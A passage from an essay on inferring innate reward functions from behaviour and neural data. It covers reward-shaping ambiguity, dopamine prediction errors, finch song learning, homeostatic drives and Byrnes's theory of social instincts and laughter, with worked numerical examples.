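γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If B has a potential of 1, and A and C have 0, the new rewards are

A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9

B to C: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0

staying at B: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1

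Staying at A still gives 0. The animal now gets a positive reward only for reaching B, and gets 0 for entering C. It should still go to C, because staying at B forever gives −0.1 at every step, which adds up to −1 after discounting. Going on to C is better than staying at B by 1 under both reward functions (1 − 0 under the original and 0 − (−1) under the new one).

The same thing happens with any choice of potentials. Along a trajectory, the potential of each place is added when the animal arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves. Everything cancels except the potential of the starting place, which the animal can't change. The maximum-entropy model can't tell these reward functions apart either, because every trajectory from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same.

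This is a serious problem for finding innate rewards. The potential of 1 at B equals B's value under the original reward function, and the animal would have had to learn that value. Under the new reward function, reaching B is rewarding in itself. So behaviour in this corridor can't show whether an animal likes B innately or has learned that B leads to something it likes. The two kinds of animal could behave differently if the corridor changed.

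Researchers can exclude some of these alternatives by restricting the form of the reward. Zhang and colleagues, for example, let the reward depend only on the state an animal arrives in. This excludes the shaped reward above, which is 0.9 for reaching B from A but −0.1 for staying at B. Excluding it may be correct here, but some animals may find it rewarding to get away from a place, and then the restriction would exclude the true reward.

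### Odd goals or bad planning?

So far we have assumed that the animal plans well, apart from some random noise. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what an observer could infer without this assumption. They define a planner as anything that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out both the reward function and the planner from it.

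Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every week. He may want money and overestimate his chances of winning, or he may enjoy the lottery and plan well. He may hate the lottery and have a planner that always picks the worst option, or he may want nothing and have a planner that buys tickets regardless. All four explanations fit his behaviour perfectly, so watching him buy more tickets wouldn't show which is correct.

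Armstrong and Mindermann show that scientists can't rule out the sillier of these stories by preferring the simplest explanation, at least if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Any description that fits must contain almost all the information in the man's policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. The silly descriptions contain hardly anything else. For example, "He wants nothing, and his planner outputs this policy" is the policy with a line or two of code added, so it is about as short as any description that fits can be. A sensible account of the man's desires and failings also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this probably makes it longer.

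In practice, nobody infers goals without assumptions. People constantly guess what others want and are often right, presumably because they share a rough idea of which mistakes humans make. The theorem is compatible with this, but it means that researchers need support for their assumptions beyond the behaviour they are interpreting. The most convenient assumption, that animals plan nearly optimally, looks doubtful in some cases. For example, the mice in the previous section that learned to report which side a pattern was on did not change their policies in the direction that would most increase their reward.

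Separating the reward from the planner correctly matters more for copying human rewards than for predicting what people will do. If researchers wrongly decide that the man loves lotteries, their model of him will still predict that he buys a ticket next week. But the plan is to give the inferred reward to a machine with a different planner. If that planner is much better than the man's, the machine will be extremely good at obtaining lottery tickets, even though he doesn't love lotteries.

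### Narrowing it down

One way to make progress is to watch the same animal in more than one environment. In 2021, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch worked out when this is enough. Take a maximum-entropy learner in a known environment, and let π(a|s) be the probability that it takes action a in place s. Every reward function that fits its behaviour has the form

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v at the next place)

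where v can be any function at all. That leaves one free number for each place, or 127 for a maze with 127 locations.

If the learner has the same reward in a second environment, its policy there gives another equation for r, with its own unknown v. Setting the two expressions for r equal gives one equation for every combination of place and action. With three actions in each place, there are 381 equations for 254 unknown numbers. If the environments are different enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. Because there are more equations than unknowns, they will usually have no solution if the animal wanted different things in the two environments.

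The junction from earlier shows how this works on a small scale. The food stays one step away while the experimenter moves the water farther away. If the mouse chooses the water at four steps but prefers the food when the water is five steps away, then with γ = 0.9 the food must be worth between 0.9⁴ and 0.9³ times as much as the water, or 66% to 73%. This range is far more informative than the original inequality, but it depends on γ. If γ were 0.8, the same choices would put the food's value at 41% to 51% of the water's.

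Cao and colleagues also show that observing a learner under two different discount factors can reveal its reward. Suppose the corridor has a side door at A, with a snack worth 0.7 behind it. With γ = 0.9, both the original reward and the shaped one send the animal to B, because 0.9 is more than 0.7. With γ = 0.5, an animal with the original reward takes the snack, since C is now worth only 0.5 from A, but an animal with the shaped reward goes to B because it still gets 0.9 for doing so. The choices differ because the shaping terms cancel only at the discount factor used to construct them.

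Experimenters can't simply set a mouse's discount factor, so changing the environment is more practical. But the reward has to stay the same throughout, which is hard to ensure because a mouse may be thirstier on the second day, or nervous in an unfamiliar maze. The proof also assumes a maximum-entropy learner, so it deals with reward shaping but doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

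Minhae Kwon, Xaq Pitkow and colleagues developed inverse rational control to address part of that problem. The method assumes that an animal acts sensibly given its beliefs about the world, which may be wrong, and estimates those beliefs together with the reward. Suppose a mouse keeps visiting a spout that has run dry. It may like the spout, or it may believe there is still water in it. If it has a false belief, it should visit less often after each disappointment, while a mouse that likes the spout should keep coming. A model that includes beliefs and how they change can use this difference to distinguish the two explanations.

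The method handles mistaken beliefs much better than other failings. A mouse that is impulsive, or that forgets what it has just learned, doesn't act sensibly even given its own beliefs, so the researcher has to add each such failing to the model by hand. The force and puck tasks also suggest that beliefs and costs can be hard to separate even in very simple experiments.

The remaining option is to use evidence other than behaviour. People can say what they were trying to do, although they are sometimes wrong. Researchers can also record from the brain. Zhang and colleagues point out that an inferred reward function implies a value and a reward prediction error at every moment, and that neuroscientists can look for these in neural recordings. A match would be evidence that the brain uses something like the inferred quantities, which behaviour alone could not provide. Dopamine neurons are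 the obvious place to look for prediction errors, but once an animal has fully learned its values, these errors are the same under a shaped reward as under the original, so they can't show which of the two the brain uses.

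## Can reward be read from dopamine signals?

Neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical that affects how connections change in other parts of the brain. Much of it goes to the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997), in *A neural substrate of prediction and reward*, argued that the firing of these neurons in monkeys looks like the reward prediction error:

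error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, V(now) and V(next) are the values of the old and new situations, and γ is the discount factor.

The neurons fired briefly when a monkey got an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, they fired at the cue and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped around the time it was due. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and the delay is too short for discounting to matter. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 for unexpected juice, 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for expected juice, and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for missing juice. The cue is unexpected, so its error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1.

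Since r is one of the terms, a researcher who can measure the error might be able to solve for the reward.

### Solving for the reward

Rearranging the equation gives

r = error + V(now) − γV(next)

Suppose the error is 0.5, γ is 0.9, V(now) is 2 and V(next) is 1. Then r = 0.5 + 2 − 0.9 = 1.6. If V(next) were 0, the same error would mean a reward of 2.5. So the researcher also has to know the animal's own value estimates, which may be wrong.

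One way to get the values is to follow the animal's learning from the beginning. Suppose an animal repeatedly gets the same reward in the same place, and each trial ends there. After each trial, the animal shifts its estimate for the place by half the error. The errors on the first three trials are 4, 2 and 1. If its first estimate was 0, the next two were 2 and 3, and adding each estimate to its error gives a reward of 4 every time. A researcher who thought the estimate shifted by a quarter of the error would get rewards of 4, 3 and 2.5, and could tell something was wrong because the rewards should be equal.

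But the first estimate is a guess. If it was −2, the next two were 0 and 1, and the reward works out to 2 every time. More trials wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict the same errors on every trial.

This is reward shaping again, the change in rewards that leaves the best policy the same. Give each situation a potential Φ, add γΦ(next) − Φ(now) to the reward, and subtract Φ from each value. The error becomes

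r + γΦ(next) − Φ(now) + γ[V(next) − Φ(next)] − [V(now) − Φ(now)]

and every Φ cancels. Perfect recordings from every dopamine neuron, throughout an animal's life, would therefore fit both reward functions equally well.

In the previous section's corridor, where food lay at C, beyond B, one animal might be born liking B and another might be born expecting something good after B. Their dopamine signals would be identical as long as the food stayed at C. If an experimenter removed the food, only the second animal would have a negative prediction error on its first trip to C. The same difference might take many trips to appear in behaviour. Recordings are therefore most useful when combined with changes to the environment.

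Dopamine signals also remove the need to assume that animals choose rationally. The equation doesn't include actions, and a monkey has prediction errors even when it sits still while juice drips into its mouth. For the man who bought a lottery ticket every week, a signal that depended on how much he enjoyed the draw itself could help show whether he loved lotteries or misjudged his chances. The researcher has to assume instead that dopamine follows the equation.

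Measurement can also distort the inferred reward. Many experiments use a fluorescent sensor that brightens when dopamine binds to it, so the data are changes in brightness with no natural zero. If a researcher sets the baseline slightly too low, every prediction error comes out slightly too high, and so does every inferred reward. The animal then seems to find it rewarding just to carry on, whatever it is doing. A machine with this reward function might put off finishing its task.

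### Mice with nothing to do

Inferred rewards and measured dopamine can also be compared directly. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared them using recordings of mice exploring an arena that contained no explicit rewards. Software had divided depth-camera video of the mice into short units of behaviour called syllables, such as grooming or sniffing. The recordings also included dopamine levels in the dorsolateral striatum. In earlier work on the same data, a simulated learner that received the dopamine signal as its reward learned to switch between syllables much as the mice did.

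Wu and colleagues instead inferred reward from behavior, using 159 sequences of syllables. They treated each syllable as a state and the next syllable as the action, with ten possible states and ten possible actions, and estimated how rewarding each transition was. The inferred rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine.

The method infers a distribution of rewards for each transition, because dopamine varied a good deal between occurrences of the same one. Behaviour can reflect this variability if the animal dislikes risk. In a simulated test, an agent chose a goal with a reliable reward over one with a variable reward in nine runs out of ten. The method found both goals and identified which had the more variable reward. But an agent might also avoid a goal because its average reward is low, and the method distinguishes these cases partly by assuming a particular attitude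 to risk.

For the mice, rewards with a skewed distribution matched the dopamine data best. Wu and colleagues chose a skewed family of distributions because earlier studies had found that dopamine signals are skewed, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. The measured distributions also often had several peaks, which a skewed curve with only one peak can't reproduce.

A correlation of 0.3 means that a straight line through the inferred rewards would account for about 9% of the variation in average dopamine. The relationship is weak, but it is interesting that behaviour alone predicts any of the variation. The relationship is hard to interpret because the comparison treats dopamine as the reward itself, while on the standard theory it is a prediction error, and the two can be very different. In the corridor, a fully trained animal has a prediction error of zero at every step forward,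 including the step to the food.

The earlier simulation doesn't settle whether the dopamine signal is reward or a prediction error, because the simulated learner could have copied the mice in either case. A prediction error is the reward plus γV(next) − V(now), which is the reward shaped with V as the potential, so a learner that receives prediction errors as its rewards has the same best policy as one that receives the original rewards.

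Dopamine might also cause the behaviour without signalling that it was good. If an experimenter triggered dopamine whenever a mouse groomed, the mouse would probably groom more, and inverse reinforcement learning would then assign grooming a high reward. The same could happen if dopamine rose for no particular reason. Wu and colleagues claim only to recover a reward distribution compatible with the behaviour, given their assumptions.

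### One number or many?

Dopamine neurons differ from one another, and some of the differences look systematic. The description so far has been simpler, with every neuron signaling the same reward prediction error at each moment.

*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Will Dabney, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) analysed recordings from mice that received rewards of unpredictable size. The same reward could make some dopamine neurons fire more than usual and others less, as though each neuron's response were measured against a different expected reward. The paper explains this with a model in which neurons differ in how heavily they weight good and bad surprises. Suppose rewards of 0 and 8 are equally likely. If an expectation moves three times as far for each unit of good surprise as for each unit of bad surprise, it settles at 6, because 3 ×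 (8 − 6) = 6 − 0. With the opposite weighting, it settles at 2. Together, these neurons can represent the spread of possible rewards as well as the average.

Because the neurons use different expectations, inferring the reward from one neuron's error can give the wrong answer. If the animal gets a reward of 5, the first neuron's error is −1 and the second's is 3. A researcher who recorded only from the first neuron and assumed it used the average expectation of 4 would infer a reward of 3.

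Rachel Lee, Yotam Sagiv and colleagues (2024), in *A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity*, proposed another reason for the differences. In their model, each neuron computes an error for only some features of the animal's situation. Take the earlier example, with a reward of 1.6, and suppose that V(now) = 2 comes entirely from a tone and V(next) = 1 entirely from the animal's location. If two neurons each count half the reward, their errors are

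tone neuron: 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −1.2

location neuron: 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 1.7

These add up to the original error of 0.5, but neither is close to it. A researcher would need to record from a representative sample of neurons or know which features each neuron covers.

Some dopamine errors may not concern value at all. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue just after a reward instead of before it. The animals formed both an excitatory and an inhibitory association between the cue and that specific reward. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue, neither association formed. Control experiments showed no sign that the cue had become unpleasant or easier to ignore. Seitz and colleagues concluded that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal that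 helps animals learn which events go together. If so, a burst of dopamine might mean only that something surprising happened, and solving the equation for reward would mistake that surprise for a reward.

### How a finch judges its own song

An experimenter who gives an animal juice knows when the reward arrives, but animals learn many skills without an external reward. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult tutor's song, typically by the age of 35 days, and then practises until its own song resembles the tutor's. It isn't fed for singing well, so its brain has to compute the reward. The brain can't do this from the sound alone, because a sound that is right at one moment in the song is wrong at another.

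Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, tested whether dopamine neurons respond to errors in a bird's song. They chose one syllable of each adult bird's song and played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over a little under half of its renditions. To the bird, this would have sounded like a mistake in its own singing. They recorded 125 neurons in 26 birds, in the midbrain area that contains the dopamine neurons. Seventeen responded to the errors, including 13 of the 14 neurons that the researchers could identify as projecting to Area X, the part of the striatum that birds need for learning song.

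The firing of these 17 neurons fell by 75% on average after a distorted syllable, and rose by 77% after an undistorted one, when the distortion would have come. The birds had presumably come to expect some distortion, so a clean syllable was better than expected. When the researchers played recordings of the song to birds that weren't singing, the neurons responded the same way to the distorted and undistorted versions, so the drop in firing during singing wasn't simply a reaction to an unpleasant noise.

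In ten birds, Gadagkar and colleagues distorted one syllable about 49% of the time and another about 20% of the time. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, the expected rewards are 0.51 and 0.80, and the equation predicts these errors:

| | Often distorted (49%) | Rarely distorted (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error, clean rendition | +0.49 | +0.20 |
| Measured change in firing | +67% | +22% |
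| Predicted error, distorted rendition | −0.51 | −0.80 |
| Measured change in firing | −59% | −63% |

The increases fit well. The decreases should have been larger for the rarely distorted syllable but were about the same for both. This may be partly because firing rates can't go below zero. A researcher who used only the decreases would have concluded that the bird expected both syllables to go equally well.

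The comparison with the tutor's song probably happens before the signal reaches the dopamine neurons. *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues, 2014) reports that neurons in an auditory area that projects to the dopaminergic midbrain responded quickly to disruptive sounds during singing but not at other times, and that birds with damage to this area learned their songs poorly. It is less clear where the bird stores its memory of the tutor's song. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong*, a review, describes experiments in which cutting one pathway into the song system disrupted learning only if the bird had not yet memorised its tutor's song. That pathway seems to matter for acquiring the memory but not for using it.

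Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, suggest that one circuit both learns the tutor's song and detects errors in the bird's own singing. Their simulated circuit receives sound, along with signals from a region that controls singing, which mark the current position in the song. During exposure to the tutor's song, the circuit's connections change to cancel the sound expected at each position. When the bird later sings, the circuit stays fairly quiet if the notes are correct, but a wrong note leaves some activity uncancelled, which is the error signal. The version that best matched recordings from adult finches learned through its inhibitory neurons. Gong and colleagues then used the circuit's errors to train a simple reinforcement learning agent, which learned to copy real songs. The simulation shows that such a circuit could supply the reward, though real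 finches may do it differently.

Distorted feedback is artificial, and adult birds already know their songs. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in Area X of six young males, aged 61 to 100 days, as they learned a total of 25 syllables. For each rendition, the researchers measured its distance from the bird's adult version of the syllable and compared this with the average distance of the previous 11 renditions. Dopamine rose after relatively good renditions of 24 syllables and fell after relatively bad renditions of all 25.

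Dopamine was higher when the current rendition of the song was better, and lower when recent renditions had been better. This is the pattern expected of a prediction error. If dopamine had reflected only the mismatch with a fixed goal, the earlier renditions wouldn't have mattered. Over the next several hundred renditions, the song also tended to shift toward the variations that had come with more dopamine.

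When quality is measured by the bird's own adult song instead of the tutor's, dopamine could appear to track quality even if it reinforced arbitrary sounds. The song would drift towards those sounds, so early renditions that resembled the adult version would be the ones that had come with high dopamine. Kasdin and colleagues have some evidence against this. When a young bird was adding a sound from its tutor's syllable to its own, renditions that included the sound came with more dopamine. They say that proving a causal role will require switching dopamine on or off for particular syllables in young birds. In adults, other researchers had already raised the pitch of a syllable by stimulating dopamine release whenever the bird sang it high.

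Dopamine in Area X may also do more than evaluate. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, report brief increases in dopamine at the start of a song. These emerged during learning, moving from later in the song to its beginning, much as the monkeys' responses moved from the juice to the cue. When the researchers inhibited dopamine signalling at the start of songs, adult birds' singing gradually and severely deteriorated. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* suggests that dopamine also influences effort in Bengalese finches. Someone who inverted the equation without allowing for these roles would count starting a song, or singing with more effort, as a reward.

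Even so, the finch is the clearest known case of a reward that the brain computes for itself. The reward function is roughly

reward at each moment = −(difference between the bird's sound and the remembered sound for that moment)

The genome can't contain this formula in full, because it doesn't contain the tutor's song, so it must provide a way of acquiring a song to aim for. Two finches with different tutors end up with different reward functions, and a researcher who perfectly recovered one bird's reward function would learn only that bird's target song. Some parts of the target may be innate, however. Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2016), in *Mind the gap*, found that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps of zebra finch song. Comparing birds with different upbringings can thus separate the innate part of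 a reward from the acquired part. If human social rewards work similarly, copying them into a machine would mean copying the way children acquire standards, and the machine would also need a good teacher.

### Does dopamine signal a prediction error at all?

Everything above depends on the equation being at least roughly right. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) argues that it isn't. In the standard theory, an animal learns how much reward follows a cue. In the paper's alternative, the animal works backwards from an important event to learn what tends to come before it. Dopamine would then indicate that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes, and would only sometimes resemble a prediction error.

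The two directions can give different results. Suppose a mouse smells an odour ten times and gets water each time, and also gets water ten times without the odour. Water follows the odour 100% of the time, but the odour precedes only 50% of the water. Now suppose a second odour comes before each of the ten extra rewards. The first odour still precedes only 50% of the water, so a mouse that learned purely from this percentage would treat the two situations alike.

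In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. Extra rewards without a cue reduced both the mice's licking after the original odour and their dopamine response to it, while extra rewards with their own cue reduced neither. On a prediction-error account, mice that get unannounced water come to expect it while they wait, so the odour raises their expectation of water by less. An accompanying commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), interprets the results as support for prediction errors calculated from the animal's beliefs about the task.

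*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that mice may generalise between cues that precede the same reward. If a mouse treats both odours as just "an odour", then an odour still precedes all the water when the extra rewards have their own cue, so learning backwards would also protect the original association. Testing this would require cues that mice don't group together, or an independent measure of how much they group the cues.

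Members of the group behind the 2022 paper have since found a result that the standard theory doesn't predict. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to associate a tone with sugar water, with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Mice took 94 trials on average to learn with the shorter wait and about 9 with the longer one. The total training time was about the same, so nine out of ten trials in the first group apparently added nothing. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many trials with the longer wait, 3.6 instead of 36. Learning backwards from each reward explains this naturally. A prediction-error model could match it with a learning rate that grows with the time between rewards, but the usual version of the theory doesn't require such a rate.

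This matters for recovering rewards even if the standard theory is right. To reconstruct the animal's values in the earlier example, we had to know what fraction of each error it learned from. Burke and colleagues' results suggest that this fraction can vary tenfold with the timing of trials. They also found that the dopamine response to the sugar itself grew early in training. If the equation is right and the sugar's reward stays the same, the response should shrink as the mouse comes to expect the sugar. A researcher who used the first response to measure the reward might therefore underestimate it.

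Researchers could try to measure values separately, and a common way is to count a mouse's anticipatory licks. But *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* reports that when extra rewards weaken a cue, licking follows the dopamine response rather than the cue's value. Using licking for V would then put a version of the error into the equation a second time.

The tail of the striatum carries a third kind of dopamine signal. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) trained mice to choose left or right depending on a sound, and found that dopamine there reflects how unexpected the mouse's own action is, given the sound. For example, turning left after a certain sound gives an error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if the mouse does so 90% of the time, and an error near 1 if it hardly ever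 does. The signal strengthens whatever the mouse repeatedly does, which helps to form habits. They found that it can't support reward-guided learning alone, and that it works alongside ordinary reward prediction errors elsewhere in the striatum.

Action prediction errors are less of a threat to the standard theory than backward learning is, because they add another signal and leave the reward prediction error in place. But the recording site matters. Inverting the equation with dopamine from the tail of the striatum would make it look as though mice enjoy doing unusual things. The wandering mice's dopamine came from the dorsolateral striatum, which is also involved in movement, but it probably wasn't purely an action prediction error. If it had been, its correlation with the inferred rewards should have been negative, because inverse reinforcement learning tends to assign high rewards to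 common transitions, which would have had low action prediction errors.

If backward learning is right, reward is even harder to read from dopamine. Researchers could still use dopamine to learn which events matter to an animal, including those that matter innately, but subtracting values from the signal would no longer give the reward. They would instead have to fit the backward model and estimate how important each event is. The two theories may well agree about a drop of water given to an untrained, thirsty mouse. They are likely to disagree most about learned cues and sequences of events, which make up most of human social life.

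Whatever dopamine neurons do with information about reward, they get it from other brain areas, so researchers can also avoid part of the dispute by studying those areas. In the finch, one of them is an auditory area that responds to mistakes. For hunger, thirst and perhaps company, some of the information comes from the hypothalamus, where researchers can look for the reward before any expectation is subtracted from it.

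## How are innate drives built, and can their reward functions be recovered?

A drink is more rewarding when you are thirsty, so the innate reward for water must depend on the state of the body. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors variables such as water, salt and temperature and helps keep them steady, a process called homeostasis. Some theorists have used homeostasis to work out what an innate reward function might look like.

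### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that each variable the body regulates has a set point, which is its ideal level. The drive, D, grows with the body's distance from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

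Suppose water is the only variable, its set point is 100, and the drive is the squared distance from the set point. A drink raises the water level by 20.

from 60 to 80: 1,600 − 400 = 1,200

from 80 to 100: 400 − 0 = 400

from 100 to 120: 0 − 400 = −400

The first drink is worth three times as much as the second, and the third is a punishment.

Squared distance is too simple when an animal has several needs, because hunger tends to make other rewards less attractive. If the squared distances for food and water are just added together, hunger has no effect on the reward for a drink. Keramati and Gutkin use a more flexible family of formulas. With a water deficit of a and a food deficit of b, one of them is

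D = √(a⁴ + b⁴)

Cutting the water deficit from 2 to 1 gives a well-fed animal a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. If the animal also has a food deficit of 3, the same cut gives a reward of only √97 − √82, or about 0.8. A researcher who measured the reward for water only in well-fed animals would therefore overestimate it for hungry ones.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal with this kind of reward will keep its body close to the set point, provided that it discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the rewards along any route add up to D(start) − D(end), so an animal could nearly die of thirst on the way and lose nothing by it. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total is

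D(start) − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₁ is the drive after one step, D₂ after two, and so on. The animal can't change its starting point, so it gets the most reward by keeping the later drives low. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount at all. I find this less convincing than the proof, since an animal that simply found thirst unpleasant at every moment would also have a reason to stay near the set point, whether it discounted or not.

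The equation shows that an animal penalized for thirst would be very hard to tell apart from one that enjoys relief. Suppose that drinking brings no reward, but at each step the animal receives a penalty of (1 − γ) times its new drive. If γ is 0.9, going from 60 to 80 now gives −40 instead of 1,200. The total discounted reward along every route changes only by D(start), which is the same for all routes. This is reward shaping again, so the best policy and the dopamine errors stay the same. The difference would matter to an engineer who copied the reward into a machine that didn't discount. With the penalty for thirst, the machine would still have a reason to drink early, but with the reward for relief it could put off drinking until the end.

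### What the brain can measure

Animals find a drink rewarding immediately, before the water reaches their bloodstream. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain estimates the effect of food and water from their taste and feel in the mouth. They simulated an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water into the mouths of one group and directly into the stomachs of the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked it until they were no longer thirsty, but the second group showed no interest in it, although it delivered the same amount of water. In another test, the experimenters split the water between mouth and stomach in different proportions, and the animals stopped after the same total amount. So the reward seems to depend on what the animal tastes, while the need depends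 on what its body absorbs.

An estimate can be wrong, which may be why animals like saccharin, a sweetener without calories. Salt is another example. Rats usually avoid very salty water, but they seek it out when their bodies lack sodium, and their dopamine response to the taste changes with their need. Sodium-deprived rats are just as keen on lithium chloride, which tastes similar but supplies no sodium.

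Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, fitted homeostatic agents to the behaviour of sodium-deprived rats. The agents then reproduced the pattern of the rats' dopamine responses, which the researchers hadn't used for fitting. This is good evidence that need affects the reward, but it doesn't identify the reward function. The researchers chose six quantities, including the set point, the learning rate and the effort of drinking, to match one number, potassium's 10% share of what the rats drank when they could choose between sodium and potassium. Many combinations of the six could have produced that number. The researchers also assumed that sodium and lithium taste the same to an inexperienced animal, so the agents' equal preference for the two was partly built in.

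Effort alone can lead a researcher to misjudge a set point. In the water example, suppose the effort of fetching each drink subtracts 500 from its reward. An animal at 60 would take one drink, with a reward of 1,200 before effort, and refuse the next, with a reward of 400. A researcher who ignored the effort would put the set point at 80.

Learning can also make an innate reward hard to recognise. Ethanol lowers an animal's body temperature, but in one experiment the drop gradually disappeared over eight days when the same cue came before every injection. On the ninth day, the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, their reward function never changed, but someone who watched only the ninth day might think that they preferred a body temperature above normal.

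Physiologists can measure and change the variables in these examples. They can remove sodium from a rat's body and see how its response to salt changes, which is much more informative than only watching it choose. A response to salt is also easier for the genome to specify than a response to insults, because the body can have a sensor for salt but not for insults.

### How to reward a concept that doesn't exist yet

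Steven Byrnes has tried to explain how innate drives can involve things that people have to learn about. His theory divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and starts life with little useful content. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains mostly fixed circuits that produce rewards, reflexes and other signals. In one of his examples, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food rewarding, slowing growth, reducing fertility and dulling pain.

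The steering subsystem also has its own crude senses. For example, the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, can respond to simple patterns of shape and motion, such as those of a skittering spider, without help from the cortex.

Suppose an acquaintance says something about politics that implies you are stupid. It stings, and Byrnes thinks an innate drive is responsible. But you had to learn what politics is, who this person is and how people imply things, and your cortex stores all of this in connections that nobody could have predicted from your genome. A theory of innate drives therefore has to explain how a fixed circuit could respond to learned knowledge, which Byrnes calls a symbol grounding problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022). Saying that the brain learns to connect the two isn't enough, because a learning algorithm needs some signal that indicates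 when it is right.

His answer is a set of small learning circuits that he calls "Thought Assessors" or "short-term predictors". Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, describes how one of them could turn a reflex into a fear of spiders:

1. The superior colliculus detects a skittering shape, and the brainstem produces a jolt of alarm.
2. A predictor, probably in the striatum or amygdala, receives signals from the cortex about what the person is seeing and thinking. It learns to predict the alarm, and the difference between the actual and predicted alarm serves as its error.
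3. Once it has learned, its prediction can set off the alarm without a spider in view, for instance when someone says "there's one behind you".

The predictor strengthens whichever inputs predict the alarm, so it works wherever the cortex stores the concept of a spider. However, if the person was daydreaming about lunch when the spider appeared, the predictor could learn to predict alarm from thoughts of lunch. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider and allowing the predictor to learn only while attention is there.

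Imprinting might work in a similar way. For a few hours on the day after hatching, a gosling learns to follow an object that looks roughly like a mother. The innate detector can't be very specific, because a gosling without a mother will follow a boot. But in nature the object is nearly always the mother, so a predictor that learned her appearance during those hours and then stopped learning would reliably recognize her.

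If this is right, the innate part of human motivation could be far smaller than the learned part. A commenter on the essay *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the brain's innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, and describing everything one adult wants would take millions or billions. Recovering the innate part would require identifying the crude detectors, the reactions they trigger, and the conditions under which each predictor learns.

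### Laughter

Byrnes has worked out one example in unusual detail. In *A Theory of Laughter*, he starts from the old idea that laughter evolved as a signal of play. Young animals practise fighting and fleeing on each other, and a signal that means "this isn't a real attack" makes it less likely that somebody gets hurt. Dogs bow, rats chirp at a pitch too high for people to hear, and humans laugh. Byrnes proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem applies roughly this rule:

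if there is some evidence of danger, and stronger evidence of safety, and other individuals are around, then laugh and feel more energetic and less worried

Tickling fits the rule well. A hand on the neck is a mild threat, and the company of a trusted friend is strong evidence of safety. If a stranger does the same in a dark street, the threat outweighs the evidence of safety and the person screams. People can't tickle themselves because they expect the touch, so it doesn't startle them.

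Nothing in the rule is specific to jokes. A baby laughs at peekaboo, and the laughter predictor learns from such episodes which situations are alarming but safe. Over many years, these come to include teasing, broken taboos and awkward goodbyes. Byrnes cites the psychologist Robert Provine, whose assistants judged only 10–20% of the remarks that preceded laughter to be even remotely funny. This is a problem for theories that treat laughter as a response to humour, but Byrnes's theory doesn't require the remarks to be funny.

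One weakness of the theory is that "danger" and "safety" are flexible words. A commenter on *A Theory of Laughter* reports that thinking of a joke feels like finding a second way to interpret a situation, without any sense of danger or safety. Byrnes could reply that confusion causes some bodily arousal, and he lists it as one source of the "danger" signal. But he admits that readers could fairly accuse him of special pleading when he explains away exceptions. Recordings from the circuit itself would be much harder to explain away. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats, but Byrnes says he can't identify the neurons that apply his rule and suspects nobody has studied them yet.

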